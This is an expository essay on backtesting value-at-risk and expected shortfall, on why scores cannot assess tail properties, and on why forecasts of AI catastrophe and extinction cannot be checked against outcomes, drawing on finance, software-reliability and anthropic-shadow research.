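The dispute was partly about the meaning of "backtestable", which nobody had defined. Acerbi and Szekely (2017) proposed a strict definition in *General properties of backtestable statistics*. A feature is backtestable if there is a function of only the forecast and the outcome whose expected value is zero when the forecast is correct and strictly increases with the forecast. The average of this function over many days shows whether the forecasts were too low or too high.

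VaR meets the definition as long as the loss distribution is continuous and has no gaps. The function is 1 − α when the loss is at or below the VaR and −α when it is above, so averaging it is equivalent to counting exceptions. ES does not meet the definition, because any function that did could be integrated to give a strictly consistent score, and ES has no such score. The variance fails for the same reason, although analysts have long tested variance forecasts without trouble.

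Acerbi and Szekely also found a weakness in the VaR test that had drawn little attention. Even the exact long-run frequency of losses above the reported VaR shows only whether the true VaR is higher or lower, not by how much. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 10 and loses more than that on 2% of days. If it loses 10.1 on each of those days, its true VaR is 10.1. If it loses 1,000, its true VaR is 1,000. Over 250 days, the expected number of losses above the reported VaR is five in both cases.

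For ES they offered an approximate test that also uses the reported VaR. Write v for the reported VaR, e for the reported ES and x for the loss. Each day's result is

e − v − max(x − v, 0)/(1 − α)

Its expected value is e − M(v), where M(v) is the same function as in the joint score. M(v) equals the true ES when v is the true VaR and is larger otherwise. With a correct VaR, the expected value is therefore exactly the reported ES minus the true ES. If the VaR is too high or too low, the test makes the reported ES look lower, relative to the true ES, than it is. Acerbi and Szekely call this a ridge backtest, because a walker who strays from a mountain ridge on either side ends up lower.

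When losses vary continuously, the error is also small. Suppose losses follow a standard normal distribution and α = 0.975, so the VaR is 1.96 and the ES is 2.34. If a forecaster reports the correct ES but a VaR of 1.86, M(v) is 2.35, and the test makes her ES look about half a percent too low. With Z₂, the same mistake has a much larger effect. Many more losses exceed the lower threshold, and the expected value of Z₂ falls from 0 to −0.21, as if the ES were far too low. Acerbi and Szekely concluded that the new test was preferable to Z₂ "in any circumstance". In a later article, *The minimally biased backtest for ES*, they present a test that minimizes sensitivity to VaR errors, and they accept that every backtest of ES has some.

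The direction of the error suits supervisors, who worry about banks that understate their risks. It doesn't help someone who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating, because a wrong VaR makes an inflated ES look less inflated. Acerbi and Szekely note that no ridge backtest of ES errs toward caution when the concern is overstated risk. Critics who think a forecast of catastrophe is alarmist would face this problem even if they had plenty of data.

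### Comparing with a standard method

So far, each test has asked whether one set of forecasts is correct. Fissler and colleagues point out that this can lead to a bad decision even when the test works. A bank whose model fails may have to fall back on the supervisor's standard method, which might fail the same test, or be worse. They proposed scoring the bank's forecasts and the standard method's on the same days with the joint score for VaR and ES. The test statistic is

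T = (the bank's average score − the standard method's average score) / (estimated standard deviation of the difference)

Lower scores are better, so a strongly negative T favours the bank. Over a long record, if the two are equally good, T is approximately normal with mean zero. The supervisor can then start from either of two null hypotheses:

- The bank's forecasts are **at least as good** as those of the standard method. The supervisor rejects this only if T is high, above about 1.64 for a 5% error rate.
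- The bank's forecasts are **at most as good** as those of the standard method. The supervisor rejects this only if T is low, below about −1.64.

The bank passes under the first hypothesis unless the supervisor can reject it, and under the second only if the supervisor can reject it. If T is 0.5, for example, neither method is clearly better on the data. The bank then passes under the first hypothesis, because nobody has shown that its model is worse, but fails under the second, because it has not shown that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues colour this middle range of T yellow, with green below it and red above it.

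The second hypothesis thus moves the burden of proof from the supervisor to the forecaster, an idea that also appears in debates about what AI developers should have to show. Fissler and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a new drug usually has to show in a trial that it works better than the alternative. Trials that only have to show a drug is not worse are known to reward sloppy work, which tends to blur real differences and so helps the drug pass. Starting from "at most as good" removes that advantage. It also makes the amount of data matter more to the forecaster, because with few outcomes T usually lands in the middle, where the starting hypothesis decides the result.

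### A poor model that passes

Fissler and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data in which they knew which forecaster was better. Each day's average loss, m, is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the actual loss is normally distributed around m with a standard deviation of 1. An informed forecaster knows m each morning and reports a 99% VaR of m + 2.33. A simple forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of losses and reports 3.29 every day.

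Over the long run, losses exceed the simple forecaster's 3.29 on 1% of days, so the forecast is right on average. But it doesn't help tell dangerous days from safe ones, because the chance of a loss above 3.29 is about 10% when m = 2 and almost zero when m = −2.

In one scenario, the bank was the informed forecaster and the standard method was the simple one. In the other, they swapped roles. Each simulated record covered 250 days, and Fissler and colleagues repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The table gives the percentage of records in the green and red zones. The rest were yellow.

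| Test | Informed bank: green | Informed bank: red | Simple bank: green | Simple bank: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional test of VaR | 89.4 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Traditional test of ES | 93.6 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Comparative test of VaR | 88.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.2 |
| Comparative test of VaR and ES | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.2 |

The traditional tests gave the simple bank a green result as often as the informed one. The simple bank's forecasts are correct given what the bank knows, and because m is independent from day to day, past losses don't help predict the next one. The simple bank's record alone could not have revealed the problem, however long it was. The comparative tests detected the problem because the standard method used m.

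Nolde and Ziegel add that traditional tests can give banks the wrong incentive, since a bank that tunes its method to do well on the test statistic may end up preferring worse forecasts. They would use comparative tests alongside the traditional ones. However, a comparative test only shows which of two methods did better, and both may be poor.

### Checking every day

The tests above assume a record of fixed length that is checked once. A supervisor who checks every week and acts on the first bad result will raise more false alarms than the test's stated error rate allows, and one who waits until the end of the year may act too late. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022) presents a test that remains valid however often the supervisor checks the record and needs no model of how losses behave.

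The method treats the test as a bet against the bank. Each day's payoff, per unit staked, is

X = max(x − v, 0) / ((1 − α)(e − v))

The payoff X of the supervisor's bet is the amount by which the loss exceeds the reported VaR, divided by the average excess that the bank's own VaR and ES imply. If the VaR is right and the ES is right or too high, the expected payoff is at most 1, so the bet does not make money on average. The supervisor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share λ of it each day, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λX. If the forecasts are correct, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so a supervisor can reject them as soon as it does, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

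For the bank with a VaR of 10 and an ES of 12, the denominator at α = 0.975 is 0.025 × 2 = 0.05. With a stake of 1%, a day without an exception multiplies the capital by 0.99, a loss of 11 multiplies it by 1.19, and a loss of 50 multiplies it by almost 9. After the year with losses between 11 and 13, the capital is about 0.6. After the year with losses up to 50, it is about 32, which is enough to reject the forecasts.

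Wang describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021. The method rejected forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks within months of the 2007–08 crisis. Evidence against forecasts with heavier tails took longer to build up. Only a deliberately cautious forecast, set 10% above the best of the others, passed.

The guarantee requires the reported VaR to be exactly right. If it is wrong, the expected payoff can exceed 1 even when the ES is correct, for the same reason that the ridge backtest errs toward caution. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, removed the need for a VaR forecast by tracking the capital for every plausible VaR and using the lowest, so that a rejection holds whatever the VaR was. Their method assumes either that losses are independent with an unchanging distribution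 or that the VaR follows a standard model of changing volatility. Some assumption is unavoidable because, as Wang and colleagues proved, no payoff that uses only the loss and the ES forecast can be fair to every correct forecast and still profit, on average, from every understated one.

### How many outcomes the tests need

Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, derived approximate lower bounds on the length of record that the method needs. They assumed that the VaR is always right and that the bank understates the gap between VaR and ES by a fixed factor, and they treated each day as a yes-or-no event.

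For a rough calculation, suppose that at α = 0.975 the true gap is twice the reported one and every exception exceeds the VaR by the same amount. With the best possible stake, about 1.3%, the capital grows by about 0.49% a day and takes about 610 trading days, or nearly two and a half years, to reach 20. If the true gap is only one and a half times the reported one, it takes about 1,630 days. Real excesses vary in size, which slows the growth further.

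All of these methods treat a miss on one day as evidence about the forecasts for other days. Losses don't have to follow the same distribution throughout. Acerbi and Szekely's 2014 tests let the distribution change daily but assume that the days are independent, and e-backtesting also drops the independence assumption. But the forecasts must come from the same forecaster or method, the loss must have the same meaning in every period, and enough periods must contain a tail loss. A trading desk meets these conditions. Someone who forecasts the harm from a technology once a year would need 610 years to collect 610 outcomes.

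## What scores cannot see in the far tail

Even millions of outcomes would not let us verify some facts about the far tail, because no score rewards a correct report of them. A finite record also cannot show that the true expected shortfall (ES) is low unless we assume a limit on how large losses can be.

### The largest possible loss and the tail index

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, studied features that describe only the extreme end of a distribution. The simplest is the largest possible loss, or upper endpoint, which is $100 billion for expert A and $10 trillion for expert B.

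When a distribution has no largest loss, statisticians often use the tail index to describe how slowly extreme losses become rarer. The tail index is γ if the chance of a loss above x shrinks like x^(−1/γ) as x grows, though some authors use 1/γ or change the sign. At γ = 1/3, a loss ten times larger is a thousand times rarer, and at γ = 2/3 it is only about 32 times rarer.

The mean of a mixture of two distributions lies between their means, but its upper endpoint is the larger of their two endpoints, however small the weight on the distribution that has it. If a forecaster gives 99.9% weight to expert A's table and 0.1% to expert B's, the mixture has an upper endpoint of 10,000, the same as expert B's. Brehmer and Strokorb call a feature that behaves this way a max-functional.

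The tail index is also a max-functional. Suppose the chance of a loss above x, for x of at least 1, is x^(−3) in one distribution and x^(−1.5) in another. In a mixture with 99.9% of the first, that chance is 0.999x^(−3) + 0.001x^(−1.5). The two terms are equal at a loss of about 100, where each is about one in a million. At a loss of 10,000 the heavy-tailed term is a thousand times the other, and the ratio keeps growing as losses get larger. The mixture's tail index is therefore 2/3, the same as that of the heavier-tailed distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that any number that orders distributions by how heavy their tails are must behave this way.

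### Why no score works for them

Osband's condition does not exclude these features. If two distributions have the same upper endpoint, so does every mixture of them. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore use a different argument, which is easy to follow with the two experts' tables:

1. Suppose some score is strictly consistent for the upper endpoint. If expert A's table is true, a report of 100 has a lower expected penalty than a report of 10,000. If expert B's table is true, the order is the opposite.
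2. Now let the truth be a mixture, and raise the share of B's table gradually from 0 to 1. The difference between the two expected penalties changes along a straight line, so at some share in between it is zero and the two reports tie.
3. At that share the true upper endpoint is 10,000, because the mixture contains some of B's table. A strictly consistent score would have to favour 10,000 there, but the score has a tie.

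At any smaller share of B's table, the score wrongly favours 100. The argument requires only that every mixture has one of the two original values, so it also rules out a score for any yes-or-no feature.

Expected shortfall (ES) has an elicitation complexity of two, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the complexity of max-functionals is infinite in a wide range of settings. In those settings, the upper endpoint cannot be calculated from any finite list of numbers that scores can evaluate. The proof assumes that each number on the list is elicitable by itself and changes continuously as the weights in a mixture of distributions change.

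Such a list fails because mixing a tiny share of a distribution with a much larger upper endpoint into the original one barely changes the numbers on the list but makes the upper endpoint jump. Brehmer and Strokorb show that when the original distribution's numbers lie well inside their possible range, any formula based on the list must give a constant value throughout a small region around them, so it cannot reflect the jump. Holding VaR fixed, the method that works for ES, does not help.

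### Reporting the whole distribution

A forecaster could instead report her whole distribution, which contains its upper endpoint and tail index, and a proper scoring rule could evaluate it. The trouble is that the score may hardly react to the tail. Suppose the true distribution is G and she reports a mixture with a share 1 − λ of G and a share λ of some other distribution F. Brehmer and Strokorb show that her extra expected penalty is at most

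λ/(1 − λ) × (the extra expected penalty for reporting G if F were true)

When the quantity in brackets is finite, the bound shrinks to zero as λ does, whatever F's tail looks like. The proof uses the definition of a proper score twice. If the mixture were true, reporting it would score no worse in expectation than reporting G, and if F were true, reporting the mixture would score no better in expectation than reporting F.

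Suppose ordinary losses never exceed 1,000 and the distribution G describes them correctly. A forecaster reports G but moves one millionth of its probability to a loss of 10^9.

| Quantity | Increase caused by the extra tail |
|---|---|
| Expected log score, per observation | about 0.000001 |
| Expected continuous ranked probability score, per observation | about 0.001 |
| Forecast mean | about 1,000 |
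| Forecast ES at α = 0.99 | about 100,000 |

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Her forecast gives every ordinary loss 0.999999 times its correct probability, which adds about one millionth to each penalty. The continuous ranked probability score squares the error in the forecast probability that the loss is at or below a threshold, then integrates over all thresholds. Her error is one millionth at every threshold between the ordinary losses and 10^9, which adds 10^(−12) × 10^9 = 0.001 to the score. But the mean of her forecast rises by 10^(−6) × 10^9 = 1,000, and its ES rises a hundred times as much, because ES averages over only the worst 1% of the probability.

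If G's expected log score is better by one millionth per observation, it takes about three million observations, or 12,000 years of trading days, for the score to favour G by odds of 20 to 1. The reverse mistake is also hard to detect. If the disaster has a probability of one in a million and a forecaster says one in a billion, her expected log score is worse by only about six millionths per observation, although she understates ES by almost 100,000.

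The joint score for VaR and ES reacts much more strongly to the size of the disaster, but its ranking of forecasters can then depend on an outcome that most records do not contain. Suppose ES is 100 if the disaster is impossible and 100,100 if it has a one-in-a-million chance per observation, and two forecasters agree on the VaR. If the disaster is possible, the forecaster who reports 100 has an expected logarithmic joint score about 993 worse than the correct forecaster's, and nearly all of that difference comes from the disaster. In a record without a disaster, she beats the correct forecaster by about 5.9 per observation. With 100,000 observations per record, the score would rank the wrong forecaster first in about 90% of records, because those records would contain no disaster. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that a badly behaved score can vary so much from record to record that realistic samples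 are too small to be useful.

The same concern arises in machine learning. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses proper scores to train AI models that predict whole distributions. It lists as a limitation that forecasts with nearly equal expected scores may still have very different tails.

### No finite record puts a ceiling on a mean

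Someone could set scores aside, estimate ES directly from a long record and attach a margin of error. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this fails even for an ordinary mean unless one restricts the possible distributions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof based on mixtures. Suppose a method promises an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution, and someone applies it to 1,000 independent losses from a distribution G with a mean of 10:

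1. Pick any higher number, such as 1,010. Moving one millionth of G's probability to a loss of 10^9 produces a distribution with a mean of about 1,010.
2. A sample of 1,000 losses from this new distribution has a 99.9% chance of containing no huge loss. It then looks exactly like a sample from G.
3. The interval has to contain 1,010 at least 95% of the time when the new distribution is true. It therefore contains 1,010 at least 94.9% of the time when G is true.
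4. Repeat the argument with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of 10^12. The mean is again about 1,010, but the chance of seeing a huge loss in the sample is now only one in a million. Continuing in this way brings the figure as close to 95% as one likes.

The choice of 1,010 was arbitrary, so the interval has to include every higher number about as reliably as it includes the true mean. It therefore has no useful upper limit. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes the equivalent result for tests. If a test of the mean keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for all distributions, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting that the hypothesized mean is wrong.

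*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) points out that some valid tests are possible simply because losses cannot be negative. A run of large losses can show that the mean is at least a certain size, and e-backtesting also relies on non-negativity when it rejects a bank's forecasts. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives a general recipe for such lower limits, which is to take the smallest value of the feature among all distributions reasonably close to the data. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, explains why an upper limit is impossible for the mean of non-negative quantities and notes that the argument extends to the largest possible value. Without further assumptions, a record can therefore show that a forecast of the mean loss is too low but never that it is too high.

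The same argument works for ES, because ES is the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes. Moving a small probability λ to a loss of size K raises ES by about λK/0.01, and making K larger raises it further without making the sample any more likely to reveal the change. VaR behaves differently because it depends on how much probability moves and not on how far. Among 299 independent losses, the largest is at least as high as the VaR at α = 0.99 with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution. (The chance that all 299 fall below the VaR is at most 0.99^299, or 4.95%.)

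*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives an error bound for VaR estimates that does not depend on the distribution, but its bounds for ES assume a light tail. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) says that a standard guarantee for ES, that the chance of a given error falls exponentially as data accumulate, holds only if the losses are very light-tailed.

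### Two questions about extinction

Whether extinction is among the possible outcomes of AI development is a question about the largest possible loss. The answer is yes or no, so no score is strictly consistent for it. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 for answering "yes", and 1 for answering "no" if extinction happens. A forecaster then minimizes her expected penalty by answering "no" whenever she thinks the probability of extinction is below 0.001, although the correct answer is "yes" for any probability above zero. A smaller penalty for "yes" lowers this cut-off, but with no penalty, "yes" is always a safe answer, even for someone certain that extinction is impossible. Her answer therefore shows whether her probability is above the cut-off, not whether it is above zero.

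Extinction by 2100 is a defined event, so the squared penalty for probabilities can in principle score a forecast of it. If extinction occurs, however, nobody will be left to calculate the score.

Other common questions about AI divide in the same way. "What is the worst that could happen?" asks for the upper endpoint, and "How heavy is the tail?" asks for the tail index. Perrier's proposal for estimating AI risk depends on experts' answers to the second question, which a scorer cannot rank without assuming a tail shape. An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking for the probability that the harm exceeds fixed thresholds, such as $100 billion or the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Each answer can be scored, but together they don't determine the distribution above the highest threshold. For deaths, the highest threshold can be extinction, which leaves nothing above it, but financial losses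 have no obvious highest threshold.

### Caps, tail shapes and tail weights

Brehmer and Strokorb note, as partial reassurance, that analysts rarely want the tail index for its own sake. Analysts usually use it to extrapolate from moderately large losses to a high VaR or an ES, which have better scoring properties. But the extrapolation is reliable only if its assumption about the tail holds.

Capping losses removes the Bahadur–Savage problem because the tail can no longer contain an arbitrarily large loss. The margin of error that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for a mean is proportional to the cap. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, it is about 4.3% of the cap on either side. If the loss is the number of people killed, the cap is the world population, about 8 billion, and the margin is about 340 million deaths.

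ES needs far more data. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives an upper limit for ES, due to Thomas and Learned-Miller, that starts at the cap and moves down as the data allow. At α = 0.99 and 95% confidence, it stays at the cap until there are about 15,000 observations. A record with no losses permits a sharper calculation, but even 298 harmless years would be compatible, at the same confidence, with a 1% annual chance of extinction. In that case the worst 1% of outcomes would all be extinction, and ES would equal the whole population. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which is hard to believe of AI.

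A cap does not make the upper endpoint elicitable, because two reports still tie for any two distributions with different endpoints below the cap. The answer can also depend on the choice of cap. Deaths have a natural maximum, but not if the analyst also counts people who would otherwise have been born.

**Assuming a tail shape** can make even the tail index scoreable. If the chance of a loss above x is exactly x^(−1/γ) for every x of at least 1, then γ is the mean of the logarithm of the loss, and squared error can score it. The assumption excludes the mixtures that cause the trouble, because a mixture of two such distributions does not have that exact shape. If the assumption is wrong, the forecast with the best expected score is the wrong number. In the mixture with 99.9% of the lighter tail, the mean logarithm of the loss is 0.334, but the true tail index is 0.667.

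*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) makes a weaker assumption. It requires only that the probability density is convex beyond some point, meaning that it falls ever more slowly, and then finds the worst case among all such tails. When data were scarce, this gave correct bounds more reliably than fitting a specific curve, though the paper lists how cautious the bounds are as a limitation. Convexity also rules out a separate lump of probability at an enormous loss, such as the disaster in expert B's table.

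Weighting scores toward the tail requires a record with enough extreme outcomes to compare forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) reviews weighted scores that remain proper, whereas scoring only the cases that turned out badly is improper. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score can ignore errors at all thresholds below a chosen level r. The censored likelihood score applies the log score to losses above r, and for smaller losses it scores only the forecast probability of staying below r.

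In the example with a one-in-a-million loss of 10^9, the censored likelihood score changes by one millionth, as the ordinary log score does. The threshold-weighted score changes by no more than the unweighted version's 0.001. Brehmer and Strokorb's bound applies to every proper score, so changing the weights cannot avoid it.

Lerch and colleagues also found in simulations that tests based on tail-weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on the ordinary log score. They compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one, using enough data for about five outcomes in the tail region. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains much of this result. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes. The log score does nearly the same, while a tail-weighted score discards some of the evidence from ordinary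 outcomes.

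## When the outcome is never observed

Every method described so far needs at least a few observed losses from the tail. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have none, for several reasons.

### Why the data are missing

By the figures of experts A and B, the disaster happens about once in 200 years, so most forecasters would never see one. Rarity also makes exaggeration hard to detect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that opposes using such forecasts to justify restrictions on AI, gives the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different events, detecting the 1% floor takes about a hundred million forecasts from each under the log score and about a trillion under the squared penalty. If they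 forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but nobody will ever answer that many questions about rare disasters.

Other forecasts take too long to resolve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the skilled forecasters. If extinction does not happen, the question stays open until 2100, by which time most of the participants will be dead.

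The process may also change, so that past periods no longer count as evidence. Years in which chatbots only answered questions provide little evidence about years in which AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change.

A forecast can also lead people to take precautions that change the outcome. Suppose an expert warns that a new model would let criminals shut down a power grid, the developer withholds the model, and the grid stays up. The warning may have been right, but the only outcome on record is the one that followed the precaution. A trading desk that sells its risky shares after a forecast of heavy losses can still use market prices to work out what the old portfolio would have lost. The developer has no equivalent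 data for working out what would have happened if it had released the model.

Finally, the event may remove the observers, as extinction would.

Waiting longer helps only when the problem is rare events or long horizons. If the process keeps changing, the extra years of data come from a different process than the one being forecast. If people act on each warning, the warnings alter the extra outcomes too.

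For harms that nobody has imagined, both the forecast and the outcome are missing. Carpenter and colleagues connect this gap to what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

### A quiet history cannot separate A from B

Experts A and B disagree only about the size of the disaster. Both of their tables give a harmless year a probability of 0.985 and an accident year a probability of 0.01. Nine harmless years followed by an accident therefore have a probability of 0.985^9 × 0.01, or about 0.0087, under both tables. Every history without the disaster, however long, has the same probability under both, because the tables give the same probability to each year in it.

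Someone choosing between the experts can use Bayes' rule to update her odds on A against B after a stretch of years. She multiplies her earlier odds by the probability of what happened under A's table divided by its probability under B's. For a quiet history this ratio is always 1, so if she finds the two experts equally credible today, she should still find them equally credible after 250 quiet years.

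Long quiet periods would not surprise either expert. Both give even 250 quiet years a probability of 29%.

Carpenter and colleagues model losses by drawing the number of events from one distribution and the size of each event from another. In this model, quiet years give information about the number of events but not about their size. A third expert who puts the chance of disaster at 5% a year gives a quiet decade a probability of only 60%, against 95% for A and B, so such a decade shifts the odds from her towards A and B by a factor of about 1.6. The joint score for value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES), in its logarithmic form, ranks A ahead of B by about 4.3 points in every quiet year, but that lead comes from how the score spreads its penalties over time and is no evidence for A's table.

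If the disaster happens, its cost will rule out one of the two tables, because each assigns the other's figure a probability of zero. Real experts would spread their probability over a range of sizes, so a single disaster would shift the odds between them without showing conclusively which was right.

### How long it takes to bound the probability

Years without the disaster provide evidence about its probability, but that evidence accumulates slowly. If the annual risk is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without the disaster is (1 − p)^n. Once that chance falls below 5%, the record rules out an annual risk of p or more with 95% confidence.

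| Annual risk to rule out | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of years without a catastrophe needed to rule out a small annual risk with 95% confidence is about three divided by the risk. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 rule out only annual risks above about 53%. The median expert's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, if AI progress is rapid, is about 0.2% a year when spread evenly over the remaining years. Showing that the true risk is lower than that would take about 1,400 years without a catastrophe.

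Those 299 years must also pass without the disaster. If the true annual risk is 0.5%, half the 1% to be ruled out, the chance of that is only 22%. So even a technology twice as safe as the standard requires would probably cause the disaster before its safety could be shown.

These figures assume a constant risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that when the risk varies, a record of survival limits only its average over the period. At 95% confidence, 299 quiet years are compatible with no risk for 290 years followed by a 28% annual risk for nine. For a technology that is becoming more capable, the risk in the most recent years matters most.

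### What engineers found when they tested software

Aviation ran into the same arithmetic decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from the best possible news, a long test without any failure. For a tester who begins with no particular opinion, they derived the chance that the software runs for a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure:

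t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A tester therefore needs a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. If we apply the formula to quiet years, ten of them imply a 50% chance that the next ten will be quiet, and a 95% chance for only about the next six months.

A tester who does begin with an opinion needs a very strong one. In the simplest version of their model, her median time to failure after a test with no failures is her median before the test plus the length of the test. If she wants a median of 1,000,000 hours and can test for 1,000, she has to start with a median of 999,000 hours, so the test barely changes her estimate.

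In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it takes to test a system by running many copies at once. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, waiting for a single failure takes about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They added that if the chance of failure changes over time, the tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

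Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long run without failures to trust the repaired software. AI developers replace their models far more often than airlines replace flight software, and each replacement could likewise introduce new faults.

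Butler and Finelli found one kind of system for which enough testing is feasible. If a system receives one input a month in real use and a tester can try ten inputs a second, 16 days of testing are enough. AI developers can do something similar by running thousands of copies of a model at once and counting the failures that occur within a single conversation or task. But the test inputs have to be representative of real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. A catastrophe would probably involve many people and systems over months, which no test environment contains.

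Another option is to trust the method that produced the software. If we start with no opinion about a method and it has worked n times out of n, the chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, that is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the next release causes one. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

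*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how to draw a stronger conclusion from the argument from method. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause a serious failure. A program without such faults never fails in that way, so the chance that this one runs without a serious failure is at least 90%, however long it runs. Testing can't give nearly as strong a guarantee over a long period. But the 90% comes from examining how people built the software, and the aviation standard lists 71 objectives for the most critical class of program. AI developers have no agreed list that would support a similar level of confidence.

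Littlewood and Strigini thought a requirement could be meaningful even if nobody could verify it. One failure in a billion hours implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a sensible requirement. But they concluded that we would not know whether a system met it until the system had been in use for a very long time. British nuclear guidelines therefore told designers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a safer plant than that allows have to add a separate safeguard.

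### Whether survival is evidence of safety

If the catastrophe is extinction, anyone who examines the record will find that it has not happened. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such a record provides any evidence about the risk.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. To show how survival biases the record, they considered an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in each million years and that humans survive only 10% of the time. The chance that humans survive a period is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, of which only 0.05 comes from periods with an eruption. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in one period out of eleven, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5 if they took this frequency at face value. Tegmark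 and Bostrom (2005) had warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security for the same reason.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. For example, one could compare an eruption risk of 50% per period with a risk of one in eleven, given a record of eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived.

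- Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of about 0.14% if the risk is 50% and 39% if it is one in eleven. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of about 280.
- Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely if the risk is 50%. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by a factor of about 72, which is what one would get by treating the record as an ordinary series of coin flips.

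Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet with no such eruptions. She and people on Earth should draw the same conclusion because they have the same facts, even though only she could have found that life on Earth had ended. Thomas disputes the usual analogy for observer selection, a fishing net with six-inch holes whose catch gives no evidence about smaller fish. Thomas argues that the holes don't depend on which fish live in the pond, whereas the existence of people to read the record depends on how dangerous the past was.

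Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold an intermediate position. From the 200,000 years that our species has existed, they conclude that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. They tested this limit against several models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past, and in the simplest model selection bias never raised the limit by more than a factor of about two. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that reached that point would do so early and see a short record. The bias can be severe only if reaching that point takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible.

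Thomas seems to have the better argument, since the calculation doesn't depend on who does the counting. He concedes that one step, how to treat evidence about which person in the world one is, will remain controversial. The dispute makes little difference for AI, because the record is so short that survival is weak evidence on either view. On Thomas's view, four years of survival favour an annual extinction risk of 0.1% over one of 5% by a factor of 1.2. On the view of Ćirković and colleagues, they favour neither.

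Humanity's longer record does not help, because earlier generations did not face this risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for new man-made dangers. Tegmark and Bostrom used how late Earth formed in the history of the universe to limit the rate of cosmic disasters, which avoids the selection problem, but they too exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology.

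### Whether VaR keeps its advantage

People who choose a measure for AI catastrophe might be tempted to follow the insurance supervisors and prefer VaR because it is easier to check. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. The elicitability of a measure is a reason to prefer it only because somebody will compare the reports with outcomes.
2. For an AI catastrophe, nobody will have outcomes to compare them with.
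3. The elicitability of VaR is therefore no reason to prefer VaR to ES for AI catastrophe.

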